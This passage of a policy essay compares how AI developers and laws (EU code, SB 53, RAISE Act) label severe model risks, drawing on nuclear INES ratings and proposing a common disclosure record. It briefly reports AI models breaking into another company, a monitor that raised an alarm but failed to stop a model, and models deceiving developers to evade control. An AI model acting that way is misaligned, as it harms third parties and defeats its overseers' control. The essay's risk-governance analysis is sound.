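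Caputo and colleagues leave open the number of tiers and the boundaries between them, because they think governments and the public should decide how much risk to accept. Other industries have set numerical limits on risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant each year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Those industries could draw on decades of data about failed components, but AI developers have much less data, particularly for catastrophes that have never happened.

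### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act require or encourage developers to describe severe risks, but none prescribes terms for how severe a model's capabilities are.

#### The European code

The EU code is voluntary, as its chairs explain in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, but it gives developers one way to meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Developers who do not sign it must show compliance another way. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

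Signatories must define their risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add other measures, such as estimates of risk. They have a lot of freedom in how they express those estimates. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, the code mentions "moderate" and "critical" only as examples of a possible score. Another example in the code pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros. One company could therefore write "critical" and another "1–2% × €5–10 billion", and both could be following the code.

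The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) includes the principle that signatories should often use at least state-of-the-art methods, which may gradually push companies towards the same practices. Signatories must also send the EU's AI Office a model report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Knowing those conditions would greatly help readers of vague phrases such as "sufficiently minimize". However, the code requires companies to publish summaries of the reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

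#### California and New York

California does define one severity term, "catastrophic risk", and the definition covers more than the number of deaths and the cost of the damage. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the harm must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. If a criminal gang closely supervised a model as it carried out a cyberattack that did $2 billion in damage, the attack would seem to fall outside the definition.

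The law also sets a baseline by excluding risks from information that anyone could already find, in much the same form, "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website to argue that a risk doesn't count, but not a rival's chatbot, so the baseline doesn't rise with each rival's release.

SB 53 gives "critical" yet another meaning. A "critical safety incident" is an event, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, and is unrelated to a Critical capability level. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the break-in would probably not qualify unless the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. A model rated Critical could therefore break into another company without causing a critical safety incident.

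The reporting duties are more useful for comparison, although each company still chooses its own thresholds. Before or when it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A delay of several weeks, like the one before xAI published a system card for Grok 4, could now break the law if the company is large enough. The developer must also publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

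New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law and requires nearly the same reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The governor signed the final version of the act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new state office can add reporting and publication requirements, so it could in principle make developers use a common format without a new law.

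*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials using that power would presumably need their own definition of "unsafe".

### A standard for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) addresses a smaller problem, how to report tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories: the test's relevance to a real threat, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's results, the results of people or other baselines, and how the developer interpreted the results.

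A developer can use STREAM as a checklist while writing a system card, and an outsider can use it to grade the finished card. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) used it to grade three reports from the spring of 2025, which predate the standard.

STREAM would help readers interpret results such as Astra's 90% on a test of laboratory knowledge, where refusals counted as correct answers. But it does not determine what a 90% score means for the chance of an attack, or whether to call it High, so two developers could meet all 28 criteria, report identical scores and still choose different labels. STREAM also covers only chemical and biological benchmarks so far, although most of its categories would work for cyber tests.

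### What happened when nuclear power got a public scale

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) is probably the best precedent for giving the public one number for a technical danger. The International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced it in 1990. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Its designers intended each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

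Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the damage to barriers inside the plant, and the failure of backup protections. An event's rating is the highest level it reaches on any of the three. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is rated 5 mainly because it badly damaged the reactor core, although little radiation escaped. Taking the highest level avoids adding together things that have no common unit, as the draft jailbreak scale does.

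People who know nothing about reactors can tell that a 7 on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is very bad. The scale worked less well during the Fukushima accident in 2011. Japan's regulator rated the accident 4 on 12 March and 5 on 18 March, then raised it to 7 on 12 April. France's regulator had publicly rated it 6 within days. Much of the change came from better information about what had already happened, but a reader who saw only the numbers could easily have thought the accident kept getting worse.

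Fukushima was also rated at the same level as Chernobyl, although early official estimates put its release of radiation at about a tenth of Chernobyl's. Each INES level represents ten times the severity of the one below, so the two accidents differed by a whole level. The ratings don't show this difference because level 7 has no upper limit. OpenAI's Critical level has the same weakness, since there is no level above it.

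The geophysicist David Smythe criticised INES in 2011 as a public relations tool rather than an objective scientific scale. He also argued that it does not separate the size of an accident from its effects in a particular place. Some of this criticism is unfair, because the scale is mainly meant for quick communication. But the official manual warns against using INES to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly because they report events differently. Ranking AI developers by a single number would be difficult for the same reason.

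INES rates events, whereas most AI severity labels rate what a model could do. The closest AI equivalent would therefore be a scale for incidents. Like INES, it could usefully rate failed protections even when nobody is hurt. For example, it could assign a level to the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm but did not stop a model.

### One scale, a conversion table or a common record

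#### One common scale

A common scale would be most useful to people who have to act on a rating quickly or add up risks from many developers. Suppose ten developers each keep their yearly chance of causing a catastrophe to one in a thousand. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1% a year. A government might accept each developer's risk but not the total, and it cannot calculate the total if each developer has only called its own risk "acceptable". Caputo and colleagues similarly argue that society accepts risk from all the developers together.

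A common scale would also stop a developer from changing a definition just as its model reached the threshold. But companies and governments would have to agree on how large a harm counts as severe, what baseline to use and what evidence to require, and they would have to agree again whenever models exceeded the top level. In biology, they could agree on the scale and still disagree about nearly every rating, because nobody can test the full threat.

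#### A conversion table

A conversion table would show which levels on the companies' scales correspond. Its great advantage is that a university or a newspaper could publish it quickly, without asking any company to change its framework. Readers could also keep following each company's commitments in its own terms.

The wording collected by the Frontier Model Forum in May 2025 is enough for a small example covering biological weapons:

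| Who gets meaningful help, and with what | OpenAI | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert, with a known threat | No label | Medium | No label |
| Someone with basic technical training, with a known threat | High | High | Critical Capability Threshold |
| Someone with little training, with a known threat | Presumably High | Critical | Critical Capability Threshold |
| An expert, with a highly dangerous new threat | Critical | Critical | No separate label |

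The table shows that OpenAI's High covers cases that Microsoft divides between High and Critical, so nobody can convert an OpenAI High into a Microsoft rating without looking at the evidence. Even the matching entries are not fully reliable, because OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Microsoft compares it with whatever is available now, including models that anyone can download. The same model could be High at OpenAI and lower at Microsoft because a free model had become as capable.

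Conversion tables also go out of date quickly. The Forum's table of cyber thresholds, dated 13 February 2026, includes an Anthropic entry for "Cyber Operations". Anthropic rewrote its policy later that month, and the current version has no cyber threshold.

#### A common record

With a common record, every developer would answer the same short list of questions about a model but keep its own labels, so developers would not have to agree on what "High" means. A reader who thinks help for novices matters most could compare that field across companies, and one who worries about stolen models could compare the results without safeguards.

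The record would also show what a company had left out. An empty field beside the question "How likely is this harm?" shows that the company has not answered it, whereas many readers find a missing label reassuring. If developers later agree on a common scale, they will need most of the same information to apply it.

A record's main drawback is that it is less convenient than a single word. Few people read the vector behind a CVSS score, and a list of eight answers will not fit in a headline. A record still seems the best place to start, because developers could begin using it before they settle their disagreements. A common scale could follow in cybersecurity, where independent tests already give comparable results.

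### A record for two cyber disclosures

The record below covers OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's launch of Claude Mythos Preview. A dash marks a question the developer did not answer in its announcement.

| Field | GPT-6 Astra, 1 September 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's label | OpenAI's Critical | None |
| Ability: what can the model do? | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems; attacks shown on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system | Find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser |
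| Actor helped: who could do more with it? | Anyone with access, since the model needs no step-by-step guidance | No actor defined, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold |
| Baseline: compared with what? | OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Size of harm: how bad could it be? | At least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars, by the framework's definition; no separate estimate for Astra | – (Anthropic rated individual flaws) |
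| Likelihood: how probable is that harm? | – | – |
| Safeguards: on or off? | Not counted in the rating; tested separately | No rating; access limited to selected partners |
| Confidence: how sure is the developer? | "We now believe"; no level given | No overall level; reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of severity ratings in a sample of 198 flaws |
| Who checked? | OpenAI, with the security company Irregular | Anthropic, with expert contractors |

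The labels suggest a large difference between the models, but the descriptions of their abilities are quite similar. The record does not show which model is better at hacking, because each company used its own earlier model as the baseline. Finding out would require giving both models the same tasks under the same conditions, as the UK AI Security Institute does in its tests. The ability field should therefore include at least one result from a shared test wherever one exists.

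Both companies left the likelihood field empty. Readers can learn from the record that each model is capable of serious attacks, but not whether a disaster is likely this year. Without guessing at a number, either company could improve on this by describing the conditions that would make the harm much more likely, such as the theft of the model's weights.

A dash is also too vague for a real record, since it could mean that the developer hasn't studied the question, has an answer it can't publish, or thinks the question doesn't apply. The record should have a separate mark for each, because a developer that has never estimated the harm is in a very different position from one that has given its estimate to a government in confidence.

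Each record needs a date and the exact version of the model. In December, OpenAI could have added the AI Security Institute to the last field for Astra, along with the result of the institute's network test and the conditions that made the attack easier. Mythos Preview would need a second record for its newer version. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold and withdraw them automatically when those conditions change. Developers could do the same with their records, as long as they kept old versions of the records available.

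Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels for audits, which could make the last field more informative. At the lower levels, the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. "Checked by an outside company, level 1" would be a more modest claim than many readers would take from "independently tested". The record should always name the scale, because these levels would add another scale from 1 to 4 to the subject, and on this one a higher number is better.

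### Objections to a common record

#### Sensitive detail

A detailed record might help attackers, so a developer should not publish a working exploit or explain which step of making a weapon its model is best at. But the fields do not require that much detail, and system cards already contain most of the information in the table. For the remaining cases, California's law sensibly lets developers remove information to protect security or trade secrets, but they must generally describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Brundage and colleagues suggest a redacted report for the public and a full one for the company's board and, in some cases, regulators.

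This leaves a real loss for outside readers, especially in biology. Someone who sees "answered in confidence" has to trust whoever received the answer.

#### Gaming

Developers could choose answers that make them look good. The baseline is probably the easiest field to manipulate, because a company can make its model's uplift look small by comparing the model with the best tools already available. The record could require two uplift figures, one against the tools of a fixed year and one against current tools. In the earlier example of a ten-step laboratory exercise, the developer would have to report an uplift of five steps over the tools of 2021 and one step over today's.

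Reporting figures for both baselines would also ease a disagreement that the Frontier Model Forum has left open. A fixed baseline may hold back a careful company while its rivals go ahead, and a moving one allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". These are good reasons to disagree about which baseline should govern a release, but they don't justify hiding either figure from readers.

A company could also run many tests and report only the most flattering results. The record should therefore give the number of relevant tests the company ran, including those it did not report. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. The prohibition would probably be easier to enforce against an invented result than against a careful selection of true ones.

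#### False precision

Developers may be tempted to invent numbers to fill in fields for size and likelihood. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and make estimates look more exact than they are, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk.

A shared vocabulary should keep likelihood and harm in separate fields and let developers give a range for each. Suppose a developer thinks that the yearly chance of an attack is between one in 10,000 and one in 100, and that the attack would kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is then anywhere from 0.1 to 100 a year. A single score from the middle of that range would hide the thousandfold uncertainty that the two separate ranges make clear. Developers should also be able to answer "unknown" when even a range would be a guess.

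#### Loss of nuance

Eight short answers cannot replace a system card of a hundred pages or more. The record for Astra, for example, leaves out Irregular's finding that the model solved none of its Elite tasks, which is one of the best reasons to doubt the Critical rating. Each field should link to the passage that supports it so that readers can find such details.

However, most people who hear about a model will never open its system card. They will see one word in a headline, possibly without its qualifications. The record would have somewhat less nuance than the full card, but far more than the word "Critical" alone. Journalists could also use it to find a plain description of what the model did, though Shao managed to give one without it when reporting on GPT-6 Cyber.

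#### Who fills it in?

Developers are the obvious choice to complete the fields on ability and safeguards because they have the model and know how they tested it, but they know much less about criminals and hostile governments. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments are better placed to find out what malicious groups can do and might want, which is much of the information needed to estimate likelihood. An agency could publish a common set of assumptions about attackers for every developer to use. Developers would then be less likely to report different risks merely because they had assumed different attackers.

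An outside body should maintain the questions, so that a company cannot redefine one after seeing its results. The Frontier Model Forum could introduce a record fastest, since its members include most of the companies that would use it, but those members would be writing questions about themselves. New York's new office would be more independent and could make the record compulsory. However, it may lack the technical staff to write good questions, and a federal law could remove its authority. The Forum could write a first draft, which the New York office, the EU's AI Office and the safety institutes would then revise. None of the rated companies would have the final say.
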